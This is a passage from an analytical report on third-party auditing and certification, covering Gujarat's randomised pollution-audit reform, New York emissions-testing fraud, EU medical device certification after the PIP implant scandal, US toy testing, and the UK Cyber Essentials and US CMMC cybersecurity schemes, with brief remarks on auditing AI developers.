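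The reason is that the board rarely punished small violations. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases, but it did so in under 10% of cases when readings were less than one and a half times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest auditor, because F was close to zero for that plant, however high p rose. Better auditing makes penalties more effective only where the regulator is willing to impose them.

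Honest auditing also did nothing about plants that submitted no audit. In a typical year, about 30% of the plants submitted none under either system, and many went unpunished despite the threat of closure. Some had changed their products, closed or argued that the rule did not apply to them, but especially dirty plants seem to have been among those that didn't submit audits.

In a parallel trial, the researchers raised the number of government inspections from 1.4 to 3.1 a year at a randomly chosen half of a larger group of plants. According to preliminary results in the project report, the board sent more than twice as many citations but did not impose significantly more of its costly penalties. Pollution fell by about 0.10 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. The uncertainty around this estimate overlaps with that around the audit estimate, so the two trials don't show that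 audits work better than inspections. But extra inspections evidently do little when they lead only to citations.

The reform was inexpensive. Rechecks cost about $180 per plant a year, and doing the audits properly cost about $400. In the journal article, the researchers put the total cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits from lower pollution at $7,300. They call these figures tentative. They had no reliable estimates of the damage pollution does in Gujarat, so they used the charges that China and Colombia impose on polluters.

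### A package that nobody has taken apart

The experiment tested random assignment, flat pay, rechecks and accuracy bonuses together, so nobody can tell from the main results which parts were necessary. With only 473 plants, the sample was too small for separate tests of each part to give clear answers.

Some weaker evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus mattered. Reported pollution in the reformed group had been drifting down as plants cleaned up, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. The ordinary group shows no such jump. Something else could have changed at the same time, however. Auditors who had recently been rechecked also reported more accurately at their ordinary plants, perhaps because they realised that rechecks could happen there too.

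The researchers also argue that each part would be weak on its own. Auditors could pocket higher pay if nobody checked their work. Rechecks would do little while plants still chose their auditors, because auditors could still win business by being lenient. Random assignment would fail if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring, and without rechecks a plant could still pay its assigned auditor on the side. This argument is persuasive but untested, and it matters for what Gujarat did next.

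### What Gujarat kept

The board's leadership approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in 2012. Because a court had created the audits, a court had to approve the changes, which it did in 2015. Since then, according to J-PAL, software has assigned the auditors, so neither the auditors nor the board's officials can influence who audits whom. Plants pay a fixed fee. The board was still allotting auditors at random for 2020–21, according to a notice reproduced in Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders On Allotment* (2020).

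3ie found in 2019 that the board had not introduced the rechecks. Officials still examined the audit reports themselves and sent nobody back to the plants to repeat the measurements. A former official said the board had adopted the suggestions it found practical and left the rest for later. 3ie suspects the reason was a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors. The researchers had already left the accuracy bonus out of their recommendations.

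Gujarat therefore uses only half of the original package, a scheme the experiment never tested. The scheme removes the auditor's incentive to please the plant in order to be rehired, but an auditor who skips the measurements or takes bribes is unlikely to be caught.

Other states showed interest but changed little. The Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017) ordered that auditors of medium-risk plants be chosen at random and paid by the board from a yearly fee charged to the plants. Plants that submitted an audit would be exempt from routine inspections. Andhra Pradesh sent delegates to study Gujarat's system. But 3ie reports that neither state had put any change into effect by 2019, and both still relied on self-declaration.

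In August 2025, India's national government issued the Environment Audit Rules, which create a profession of registered environment auditors and require that they be assigned at random (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025). Auditors may not have a financial interest in a project they audit or review their own earlier work, and the government can suspend or bar those who falsify data.

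The rules are less clear about who hires the auditor. One provision requires random assignment, but another includes among an auditor's duties audits done "upon assignment by the project proponent" (the company that runs the project). Auditors have the power to enter premises and take samples only for audits assigned by the government or its agencies. The rules leave fees to later guidelines and give a designated agency the general task of monitoring auditors' performance. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility. If the provision for company-assigned audits lets companies pick their auditor in practice, the rules will recreate the system that failed in Gujarat.

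Giving the regulator control of the money may create another conflict of interest. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that permits are the biggest source of revenue for several state pollution boards, so the boards too may have a reason to be lenient.

### Competition among smog-check stations

The Gujarat experiment changed both the payment and the customer's freedom to choose the auditor, so it doesn't show which is the main source of the trouble. Vehicle inspections in New York State offer some evidence. The private garages that test exhaust emissions there compete for motorists but have little freedom to compete on price. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at 11,423 of these garages.

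A motorist wants the car to pass, and a garage that passes it can hope for repair and service work worth thousands of dollars over the years. Mechanics can make a temporary adjustment that gets the car through the test, or test a cleaner car in its place. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York estimated that stations fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed.

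Stations with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. Each additional competitor, up to about the sixth, made stations more lenient, though by less each time. New stations, which had few regular customers and might not survive, responded most strongly to competition, while stations whose customers were unlikely to leave responded less.

The researchers did not assign competitors at random, so busy areas might simply have had cleaner cars. From 2004 New York tested cars from model year 1996 onwards by reading their onboard computers, while older cars still went through a tailpipe test that is easier to manipulate. The effect of competition was significantly larger for the cars whose results were easiest to manipulate, and cleaner cars in busy areas would not readily explain that difference.

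Fixing the price evidently does not remove the conflict of interest if the audited company can still switch auditors. This supports Gujarat's decision to keep assigning auditors at random. It also suggests that governments may not improve auditing by licensing more auditors. New entrants push up quality in most markets, but companies choosing an auditor want leniency, so new auditors compete by offering it.

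Duflo and colleagues accept in principle that a market with only a few auditors might report more reliably, since each auditor has more reputation to lose. But they point out that in the United States even highly concentrated markets have not kept reporting reliable without oversight. Their main example is the credit rating agencies before the financial crisis.

### When the audit is a judgement

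Together, the two studies support not letting companies choose their auditors, setting a fee that covers the real cost of an audit, and having someone else repeat a random share of the work. Companies can still pay for the audits through a levy, as long as the amount doesn't depend on the result. Critics raise the same conflict of interest against proposals for private verifiers of AI developers, so these remedies are worth considering there too, though some transfer better than others.

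Random assignment requires a supply of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had dozens of firms that could sample wastewater, and a new one could learn what it needed in a day's visit. An auditor of a frontier AI developer has to understand the company's models, internal tests and security before it can give a useful opinion. For such cases, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year, as one might with a financial auditor who must learn a client's books. However, longer assignments give the auditor and company more time to become friendly. A regulator could also choose the auditor itself from a short list, without a lottery, since the most important thing is that the company doesn't choose.

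Rechecks would be even harder to apply to AI audits. They worked in Gujarat because two competent people who sample the same pipe within days of each other should get similar numbers, so a large and consistent gap pointed to a false report. A second auditor could similarly check some parts of an AI audit, such as whether a developer ran the tests it promised in its framework or restricted access to its model weights, because these are largely matters of fact. But in an adequacy assessment, two honest experts may disagree about whether the safeguards are good enough. A recheck could not then distinguish leniency from a difference of opinion, and a bonus for matching the recheck would reward assessors for guessing what their colleagues will say.

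A regulator can test an auditor on a case where the regulator already knows the answer. The project report describes a proposal by the economist David Rahman in which an employer secretly adds $20 to a cash register to see whether the person monitoring it reports the surplus. Doing this with factories would have meant asking plants to pollute more, which the researchers thought impractical. It might be easier in an AI audit, where the regulator could ask a developer to place a known breach of its own rules among the records the auditor examines. The test would show whether the auditor looks carefully and reports what it finds, but not whether the auditor is right that a model's remaining risk is acceptable, because nobody has an independent measurement of that risk to compare with the auditor's opinion.

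## European product rules and the certification of medical devices

The European Union had good reason to tighten its rules for medical devices in 2017. A private certifier had vouched for a French maker of breast implants for years while the company filled them with industrial silicone. After the EU tightened the rules, it ran short of certifiers.

### Requirements, standards and modules

European product laws used to contain the technical details. *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (European Commission, 2022), the official handbook, calls this the Old Approach. Legislators had to agree on every specification, which could take years. Since 1985, most new product laws have stated only broad requirements, for example that a machine must not injure its operator, and three European standards bodies have supplied the details.

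A standard becomes a harmonised standard when one of these bodies writes it at the Commission's request and the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A product that follows it has a presumption of conformity: authorities must assume the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence that it doesn't. Manufacturers may use a different solution, but they then have to prove that it meets those requirements. Most follow the standard, so in practice the people who write standards, many of them from industry, decide much of what the law requires.

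Two laws from 2008 form the core of the New Legislative Framework, which standardises how manufacturers show that they comply with EU product rules. One covers accreditation and market surveillance, and the other is a template for writing product laws. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that the template offers eight assessment procedures, called modules A to H. Legislators choose which modules are acceptable for a product, and the manufacturer can often pick among those.

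| Module | What the manufacturer does | What the outside body does |
|---|---|---|
| A | Checks its own product and declares that it complies | Nothing |
| B | Submits the design, usually with a specimen | Examines the design and certifies it; C, D, E or F must follow |
| C | Declares that its products match the certified design | Nothing, in the basic version |
| D | Runs a quality system for production and final testing | Audits that system |
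| E | Runs a quality system for final inspection only | Audits that system |
| F | Submits finished products | Checks every one, or a statistical sample |
| G | Submits a one-off product | Checks that product |
| H | Runs a quality system from design to final testing | Audits that system; in the variant H1, also examines the design |

The module letters don't consistently go from lenient to strict. Module H covers more of the manufacturer's work than any other module, but the outside body may never test a finished product, which it must do under modules F and G.

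After the assessment, the manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. The mark is therefore the manufacturer's own statement. It looks much the same on a pacemaker as on a toy that no outsider examined, but if an outside body took part in checking production, its four-digit number appears beside the mark.

These outside bodies, called notified bodies, are private organisations that an EU country has designated for the task, usually after accreditation. Each country has a single accreditation body, a non-profit public authority, so the accreditor cannot lose customers to a domestic competitor. Notified bodies, however, compete for customers. Under the medical device rules of the 1990s, a manufacturer could apply to any suitable notified body and paid the one it chose, much as factories did in Gujarat before the reform.

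National authorities carry out market surveillance, which means checking products already on sale and ordering withdrawals or recalls. For products under module A, this is the only outside check the law provides. The EU's AI Act applies many of the same procedures to the AI systems it classes as high-risk.

### What the notified body didn't look at

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had approval to make breast implants with medical-grade silicone. It used industrial silicone instead for several years and harmed thousands of women around the world, according to the European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU) 2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025). Breast implants had been in class III, the highest risk class, since 2003, so PIP could not certify them itself. Its notified body was the German certifier TÜV Rheinland.

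Medical device law has its own assessment procedures, but the one PIP used closely resembles module H1. TÜV audited the quality system, and the law required an examination of the design dossier, which described the implant PIP was supposed to make, but neither check required anyone to open an implant and inspect its contents.

TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, so PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors came. TÜV never inspected the company's business records or ordered an inspection of the devices. The French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010. A French court convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, in 2013, but by then the company was insolvent and could not compensate the patients.

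Volkswagen's engineers knew what the emissions test involved, and PIP knew when its inspectors would arrive. But PIP's deception was much cruder. An inspector might have uncovered it with an ordinary check of invoices, by noticing that PIP had bought far too little approved silicone to fill the implants it sold.

### The duties of a certifier

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, received PIP implants in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV for €40,000, arguing that it would have discovered the wrong silicone if it had checked the delivery notes and invoices. Two German courts rejected her claim. The appeal court reasoned that TÜV's work was not meant to protect patients, and that regular announced visits were enough when nobody suspected wrongdoing. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU's highest court what European law required of a notified body.

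In *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or inspect business records, although the law allowed it to do all three. But a body free to ignore warning signs could not do its job, so it had to stay alert. If evidence suggested that a device might not comply, the body had to take every step necessary to find out whether the certificate should stand.

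This duty is weak because it applies only once a certifier has evidence, and a certifier that never inspects the manufacturer's records is unlikely to find any. A certifier can therefore limit its obligations by investigating less.

The Court said that the purpose of certification was to protect the people who use the devices, disagreeing with the German appeal court. But it held that national law determined whether patients could claim compensation from a careless notified body. The rules required notified bodies to carry liability insurance, but the Court found that this requirement alone gave patients no right to claim.

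National courts then reached different results. The German federal court dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017. In France, a commercial court in Toulon had found TÜV liable in 2013, and an appeal court had cleared it in 2015. The Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, overturned the appeal court's ruling in 2018, and in May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV had been negligent.

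These rulings matter for deterrence because PIP, the manufacturer, was bankrupt and could not have paid for the damage. TÜV was solvent, so it had a reason to inspect more carefully if it expected to pay for its mistakes. In practice, that incentive was weaker because a lenient certifier's liability depended on where the patient sued, and the Paris ruling came 11 years after the fraud was discovered. Insurance weakens the incentive further, unless insurers charge careless certifiers more.

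### A stricter law and a shortage of certifiers

Besides PIP's implants, some metal hip joints and surgical meshes had also harmed patients. In its evaluation, the Commission traces these cases partly to thin clinical evidence and weak oversight of notified bodies. Countries designated and monitored these bodies differently, so patients' protection depended on which body the manufacturer used. The EU tightened the rules for designating notified bodies in 2013 and adopted the Medical Devices Regulation in 2017.

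The regulation requires more clinical evidence from manufacturers. Experts from the Commission and other countries help assess any organisation that wants to become a notified body. Notified bodies must visit manufacturers without warning at least once every five years and test samples. Under this rule, PIP would have faced at least two surprise visits in the decade when TÜV made none. Certificates last at most five years.

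The new requirements also applied to devices already on the market, so manufacturers had to get new certificates for products they had sold for years. But notified bodies could not issue these certificates until they received new designations themselves. The first designation came in January 2019. Manufacturers were supposed to start complying in May 2020, so more than half of their preparation time had already passed.

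Because of the pandemic, the EU postponed the regulation's start by a year, to May 2021. There were then about 20 notified bodies. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications and received 1,990 certificates. By December 2025, there were 51 notified bodies, plus 19 under a companion regulation for diagnostic tests, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). Rzeczpospolita's *UE chce uprościć przepisy o wyrobach medycznych* reported in April 2026 that certification can still take 13 to 18 months.

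To avoid shortages in hospitals, the EU repeatedly extended the deadline for devices with old certificates. The deadline had been May 2024 and is now the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk. For some diagnostic tests, it is the end of 2029. A device approved under the old rules, which failed to stop PIP, can therefore remain on sale more than 11 years after the EU adopted new ones.

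The Commission blames the stricter requirements and manufacturers' poor preparation as well as the lack of notified bodies. The shortage was partly a side effect of vetting notified bodies more carefully, because the designation process was slow and varied between countries.

### What certification cost

About 90% of Europe's roughly 38,000 medical technology companies are small or medium-sized, and most of those have fewer than 50 employees. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation* (2025) concludes that compliance costs are disproportionate and affect small firms and makers of niche devices most.

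The Commission estimates that its proposed simplifications would save more than €3 billion a year. Spread evenly over the 38,000 companies, that would be about €80,000 each. This is only a rough indication of the burden, since some of the savings would go to others and costs vary greatly between makers of sticking plasters and makers of heart valves.

Some manufacturers stopped selling products or launched them elsewhere first. The evaluation finds that certain devices have become harder to get, especially those that are innovative or meant for small groups of patients. Andreas Glück, a member of the European Parliament, told its health committee that many devices had disappeared because of bureaucracy rather than safety problems. In its statement *Revision proposal is first step towards fixing Europe’s complex Medical Devices* (2025), the industry association MedTech Europe also complains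 of certification bottlenecks and fewer products for patients.

A safety law can succeed by getting a dangerous product withdrawn. But a manufacturer may also withdraw a safe device because it sells too few to justify a new certificate. Patients then lose a treatment even though no certifier has found anything wrong with it.

The case against the regulation relies heavily on evidence from the companies that pay to comply with it. When the Commission asked for evidence in 2025, it received 427 valid submissions, of which about 61% came from companies and business associations and one came from a consumer organisation. The evaluation reports that patients are benefiting from stronger safety requirements, but cautions that data are limited and that costs and benefits are hard to quantify. The number of injuries the regulation has prevented is not yet known.

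### The Commission's retreat

In December 2025 the Commission proposed to loosen the rules. Certificates would no longer expire after five years, and notified bodies would review them periodically, depending on the risk. For medium-risk devices, the bodies would examine fewer technical files. They could replace visits with remote audits. They could also carry out routine audits only every two years if no safety problems had appeared. Small manufacturers would pay lower fees. Rzeczpospolita reports that the plan would limit an assessment to about 110 days.

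Some of these changes remove work that does little for safety. The EU's health commissioner, Olivér Várhelyi, complained that a screwdriver used with a pacemaker can fall into the same risk class as the pacemaker.

Limiting unannounced audits is harder to defend. Notified bodies would conduct them only "for-cause", meaning when they had a specific reason. TÜV reported no such reason in the years when PIP was cheating, and the German appeal court excused TÜV's announced visits on that ground. Random surprise visits can catch companies that nobody suspects, and limiting them to suspicious cases would save money mostly by giving up that advantage.

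The proposal is stricter about the notified bodies. Teams with experts from the Commission and other countries would monitor them at least every two years, in place of a full reassessment every five. The Commission could set the level and structure of their fees, but manufacturers would still choose their notified body, as motorists in New York choose their garage.

Notified bodies object to the plan, warning of greater risk to public health and higher long-term costs (Yeo, 2026, *EU Notified Bodies Say MDR/IVDR Proposals Would Carry Increased Risk*). In a response with input from about 50 of their experts, Team-NB (2026) instead proposes incentives that reward good compliance. The bodies have a stake in the outcome because they earn fees from the audits the Commission wants to cut, but they also know better than most what audits find.

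The European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026 by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions. According to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, the committee wants to halve the assessment fees that small companies pay for devices for children or rare conditions. It also wants notified bodies to make more use of earlier audits, including those from other countries. The full Parliament expects to vote between 14 and 17 December, after which it can start negotiating with the member states' governments.

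### Children's products in the United States

The United States had the same cost problem with much simpler products. In 2007 companies recalled millions of toys, many of them because of lead paint. Congress responded with the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008, which set strict lead limits. The Act also requires anyone who makes or imports a product for children aged 12 or under to have an approved outside laboratory test it against the applicable safety rules, and then to issue a certificate based on the results.

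The price of a test depends on the design and materials, not on how many copies the company sells. Suppose testing one toy design costs $500. A company that sells 50,000 of the toys pays one cent per toy, while a woodworker who sells 50 pays $10 per toy, which could be the entire profit. Small makers of toys and clothes protested that the law would put them out of business, although cheap mass-produced imports had caused most of the alarm.

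The law also let manufacturers test products in their own laboratories if the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency in charge, was satisfied that management could not influence the results. Small companies could hardly use this option, but Mattel, a large company whose recalls had helped prompt the law, obtained approval for several of its laboratories.

The agency eased the burden on small makers in stages. It suspended enforcement of many testing requirements in February 2009 and kept extending the suspension, in some cases until the end of 2011. It also exempted certain materials, including untreated wood and most textiles, from lead tests because they contain too little lead to matter.

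In 2011 Congress exempted small-batch manufacturers from some outside laboratory tests. To qualify, a company could have no more than $1 million in annual sales and make no more than 7,500 units of the product a year. It still had to obey every limit, but it could use other evidence to show that it met many of them. Outside tests remained compulsory for some of the most serious hazards, including lead paint, small parts that could choke a child, and unsafe cribs.

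The exemption lowers the cost of compliance but also the chance that someone notices a violation before the product is sold. This trade is sensible for toys, because a maker of a few hundred wooden trains can harm only a limited number of children. It would make less sense for implants, because a small company's heart valve is as dangerous to the patient as a large company's. Lower fees, which the EU is considering, would help small firms without removing the check before sale.

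### When the duty comes before the certifiers

The European and American laws both set deadlines that the authorities then postponed. A company that expects a postponement has less to lose by waiting. In the earlier invented example, the firm adopted a $2 million practice because it faced an expected penalty of $6 million. If the firm thinks there is a 70% chance that the government will postpone the deadline, the expected penalty for missing it falls to $1.8 million, which is less than the practice costs. Firms that wait also make postponement more likely, because a government is reluctant to ban half the products in a market.

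A shortage of certifiers also weakens the incentive to comply, because a manufacturer that meets every requirement but can't get an assessment in time loses its sales just as a violator would. The threat of exclusion then no longer separates careful companies from careless ones, and the shortage favours companies with the money or connections to book a certifier early.

The EU dealt with part of this problem in 2023 by extending the deadlines only for manufacturers that applied for a new certificate by May 2024 and signed an agreement with a notified body by that September. Companies could no longer do nothing and hope for another extension, though patients still had to rely on the old certificates in the meantime.

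Governments could also end a shortage of certifiers by making it easier to become one, but this is how Europe got notified bodies of uneven quality. It would be safer to designate certifiers first and require certification only when they can handle the expected applications, beginning with the most dangerous products. But slow designation would then delay the whole law, and companies that oppose the law would have a reason to keep designation slow.

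## Cybersecurity certificates: cost and awareness among small firms

Cybersecurity certificates cover the practices an organisation follows, because its computer systems and the attacks on them change constantly, whereas a toy stays much the same after a laboratory tests it. Britain has offered a certificate since 2014, and it is voluntary for most firms. The US Defense Department, which the current administration calls the Department of War, tried to make one compulsory for many of its suppliers. In July 2026 it suspended the requirement for outside checks, which was due to take effect four months later.

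### Five basic controls in Britain

The British scheme, Cyber Essentials, covers five kinds of control: firewalls, secure settings on devices, limits on who can access what, protection against malware, and prompt software updates. The controls are meant to stop common attacks that need little skill.

At the basic level of Cyber Essentials, a firm answers a questionnaire about its systems and a certification body reviews the answers. Nobody tests the systems, so the certificate is close to a self-declaration. At the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an outside assessor tests them. Both certificates last a year. In recent years the basic fee has ranged from a little over £300 plus tax for the smallest firms to about £600 for large ones, while Plus costs considerably more. Since 2014 central government has required a certificate for some contracts, mainly those in which a supplier handles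 personal or sensitive information.

Few firms have heard of the Cyber Essentials scheme. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) by DSIT, the British department for science and technology, covers 2,112 businesses interviewed between August and December 2025. Only 17% recognised the scheme's name when the interviewer mentioned it. The share was 14% among micro businesses (fewer than ten employees), 25% among small ones (up to 49) and 64% among large ones.

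In a survey of UK businesses, 5% said they held the basic Cyber Essentials certificate, up from 3% a year earlier. The figure was 12% for small businesses and 35% for large ones. The overall figure of 5% is probably too high. The survey's totals imply about 1.4 million businesses, so 5% would be about 70,000, but the UK government counts 38,591 basic certificates issued in the year to June 2025, and some of those went to charities and public bodies. Respondents may have been guessing. Although each was the person most responsible for cybersecurity at their firm, 18% didn't know whether it held Cyber Essentials, Cyber Essentials Plus or ISO 27001.

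Many more firms follow the practices than hold the certificate. In the survey, 24% of all businesses and 70% of large ones reported controls in all five areas. An assessor might reject some of these controls, but many firms apparently have most of what certification requires and see no reason to get certified. Among firms without controls in all five areas, security updates seem to be a common gap. Only 34% of businesses have a policy of installing them within 14 days, while 81% keep their malware protection up to date.

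Publicity may not greatly increase uptake of Cyber Essentials, even though the number of small businesses that hold the certificate is nearly half the number that have heard of it. Firms often hear of the scheme because a customer has asked for the certificate. One small technology business told DSIT's interviewers that it was looking into Cyber Essentials purely because clients wanted it. Firms that learn of the scheme from an advertisement would have less reason to apply.

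### The insurance figure

Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) is the official study of whether the scheme works. The UK government's summary of the findings, *Cyber Essentials scheme*, reports that the scheme protects organisations of all sizes, including large ones that also use other standards. CyberSmart (2024), which has a commercial interest in certification, reports that 69% of those surveyed felt more competitive after certifying and 80% agreed that a certificate can reduce the cost of a common, unsophisticated attack. These are opinions, mostly from organisations that had chosen to certify, and respondents would rarely know about attacks that the controls had stopped.

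Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reports that certified organisations are 92% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim than uncertified ones. The data come from the provider of the free insurance that accompanies certification. The UK government cited this figure in a 2026 publicity campaign as proof that the scheme works.

Selection could explain much of the difference, since firms that choose to certify were probably more careful already. The two groups may also hold different kinds of insurance. A certified firm can receive its policy without seeking one, so it may forget about the cover or find that it excludes a loss. A firm that buys cyber insurance separately may do so because it expects trouble.

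A 92% difference means that uncertified organisations claim 12.5 times as often as certified ones. Carefulness alone is unlikely to produce such a large gap, but several smaller differences could, because their effects multiply. Suppose that certified firms started with half the risk and were half as likely to claim after an incident. Uncertified firms would then claim four times as often even if the certificate did nothing, and the certificate would account for the remaining factor of about three, a 68% reduction in claims. Three independent differences that each cut claims by 57% would explain the entire gap.

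Some uncertified firms have all five controls, which biases the comparison with certified firms in the other direction, towards understating what the controls achieve. The controls probably bring some benefit because they block well-known routes of attack, but the insurance figure can't show how large it is. A government could measure this benefit by offering free certification to a random half of a group of insured firms and comparing the two halves' claims, much as the Gujarat researchers compared factories.

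### American suppliers vouching for themselves

The Defense Department has much more to lose from a careless supplier than most buyers do, because foreign states try to steal weapons designs from its contractors. Since 2016 it has required suppliers that handle controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, to meet 110 security requirements. Suppliers vouched for their own compliance. The department's Inspector General found in 2019 that contractors did not consistently meet the requirements, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

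Congress then told the department to create a consistent framework, and the department launched the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020. Firms complained about the cost and complexity, so the department simplified the scheme and issued a final version in 2024. It has three levels, and firms at every level must also affirm each year that they comply.

| Level | Information the firm handles | Requirements | Who assesses the firm |
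|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary contract information that isn't meant for the public | 15 | The firm itself, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The firm itself or, if the information is defence-related, an outside assessor, every three years |
| 3 | Controlled unclassified information for critical programmes | 134 | A Defense Department team, every three years |

Under Level 2, contractors hire and pay private assessment organisations. The Cyber AB, a private accreditation body under contract to the department, authorises these organisations and lists them on its website. Before it does so, government assessors check that each organisation's own systems meet the 110 requirements. This check shows whether an assessor can protect its clients' secrets, but not whether it will fail a client that doesn't meet the requirements.

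The scheme also still uses the 2020 version of the security requirements, which NIST replaced in May 2024. Officials at the accreditation body and its training arm told GAO that they could need up to a year after a rule change to update the courses and exams for assessors.

### From phased introduction to suspension

The department began a three-year rollout of the scheme on 10 November 2025. Phase I required only self-assessments. Phase II, due a year later, would have added outside assessments at Level 2. The department's own assessments at Level 3 were to follow in November 2027, and the scheme would have covered all relevant contracts from November 2028.

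*Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors* (Poireault, 2026) reports that about 80,000 firms were expected to need an outside assessment. In an October 2025 survey by CyberSheath, which sells compliance services, only 1% of contractors felt fully prepared for one.

On 13 July 2026 the department suspended Phase II. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, blamed high compliance costs, complicated timelines and "severe shortages in third-party assessment capacity", according to MeriTalk. Under a memo of 3 September, contracting officers must remove outside assessments from contracts. The 110 requirements still apply, and the department enforces them through self-assessments and selected government-led checks.

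A task force has reviewed the scheme, and its options include clearer guidance for assessors, credit for work done under other security standards, and a narrower restart of Phase II, according to Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*. The department had not approved any of them by the end of October, and Phase II was still on hold when small contractors testified to Congress on 18 November. The department again relies mainly on suppliers' own statements about their security, more than seven years after the Inspector General's finding.

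The Cyber AB told the department that there is no substitute for third-party checks. Its own role depends on such checks, but the history supports its claim. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) describes two industry surveys from August 2026 in which contractors had become more confident of their compliance, but their ability to prove it had not kept up.

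Self-assessment still carries a legal risk. In November 2026 the defence contractors ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace agreed to pay $13 million to settle allegations under the False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for government money. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) lists inaccurate self-assessments, missing security plans and missing controls among the allegations, and says the government did not need to identify a breach. The penalty F can therefore be large even without certification. But the alleged failings went back to January 2018, so the chance of prompt detection, p, was evidently low.

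Some contractors kept working towards certification after the suspension. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes a survey in which 78% of respondents were continuing or already certified, and few large contractors had relaxed their demands on subcontractors. Redspin, which ran the survey, is an assessor, and the firms that answered were probably more committed than most. Still, private customers can evidently keep up some of the pressure to certify after the government stops.

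### Which barriers a purchasing requirement removes

A government can encourage certification without fines by buying only from certified firms. This raises m, the market value of the certificate in the adoption condition, because an uncertified firm loses the contract.

Requiring Cyber Essentials for some government contracts largely solves the awareness problem among firms that bid, because they learn about the certificate from the tender. Most British cafés and builders never bid for these contracts, so they don't learn about it this way. Private buyers can reach some of them, and several large British banks have joined the NCSC in promoting the certificate to suppliers.

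The buyer's own staff also need to know about the scheme. US Defense Department officials must decide which CMMC level each contract needs. Programme managers wanted about 113,000 of the department's purchasing staff to take an introductory course within a year of the scheme's start. GAO found that 267 had completed it by September 2025, seven months after the course opened.

Even contractors who know CMMC well may not know whether it applies to them, because that depends on whether they handle controlled unclassified information, and the government often labels documents inconsistently. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports from the November hearing that some firms protect an entire package of data because they cannot tell which part is sensitive. Allison Giddens, who co-owns a manufacturer of precision parts, explained that a subcontractor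 who hardens metal needs the full engineering drawing, which would be useless without the sensitive details. The subcontractor may then have to meet the security requirements too.

A purchasing requirement leaves this confusion in place and makes it more expensive, because a firm that guesses wrong can lose the contract or pay for an assessment it didn't need. According to Lyndon Lattie, who runs the five-person company SmartCert, the task force concluded that clearer labels could reduce the number of firms facing these costs more than any other measure. Only the government and its main contractors can fix the labels.

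Cost is the hardest barrier for small firms, which make up about three-quarters of the department's suppliers. GAO gives the official cost range as $4,042 to $117,768, depending on the type of assessment. In the 2024 rule, the department estimated that an outside Level 2 assessment would cost about $105,000 for a small firm and $118,000 for a larger one. At those prices, a firm with ten employees would pay about $10,500 per employee, while a firm with 1,000 would pay about $118.

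Lattie's company received a quote of just under $200,000 for certification, including preparation and any repairs needed to pass. At a 10% profit margin, it would need about $2 million in defence contracts to earn that back. A British micro business with the same margin would recover the fee for a basic Cyber Essentials certificate from little more than £3,000 in sales. Cost might therefore explain why small American firms leave the defence market, but the fee can hardly explain why so few British firms certify. Some British firms would also have to pay for better security, however.

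Much of the cost of the US Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) comes from the security measures rather than the assessment. Hive Systems, citing the trade publication Federal News Network, reports that the department's internal summaries cover 997 responses to its request for comments on CMMC. Respondents often mentioned software licences, specialised systems, documentation and uncertainty about what to protect, and some also mentioned assessors' fees. The official estimates leave out the cost of meeting the 110 security requirements, on the grounds that suppliers already had to meet them.

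Suspending outside assessments saves some firms a real expense, but it also lets others keep avoiding a duty they have had for years. A supplier that truthfully reported full compliance has already paid for its security and needs to pay only for the assessment. If a supplier must spend heavily to pass, its earlier reports were probably wrong, unless it is new to this work.

The department could reduce the cost to firms without dropping the check, for example by paying part of it. It already offers free advice and tools through Project Spectrum, which had 21,535 participating companies in July 2025, out of roughly 200,000 suppliers. Witnesses at the November hearing also proposed secure online workspaces, where a small firm could use sensitive files without building its own protected system.

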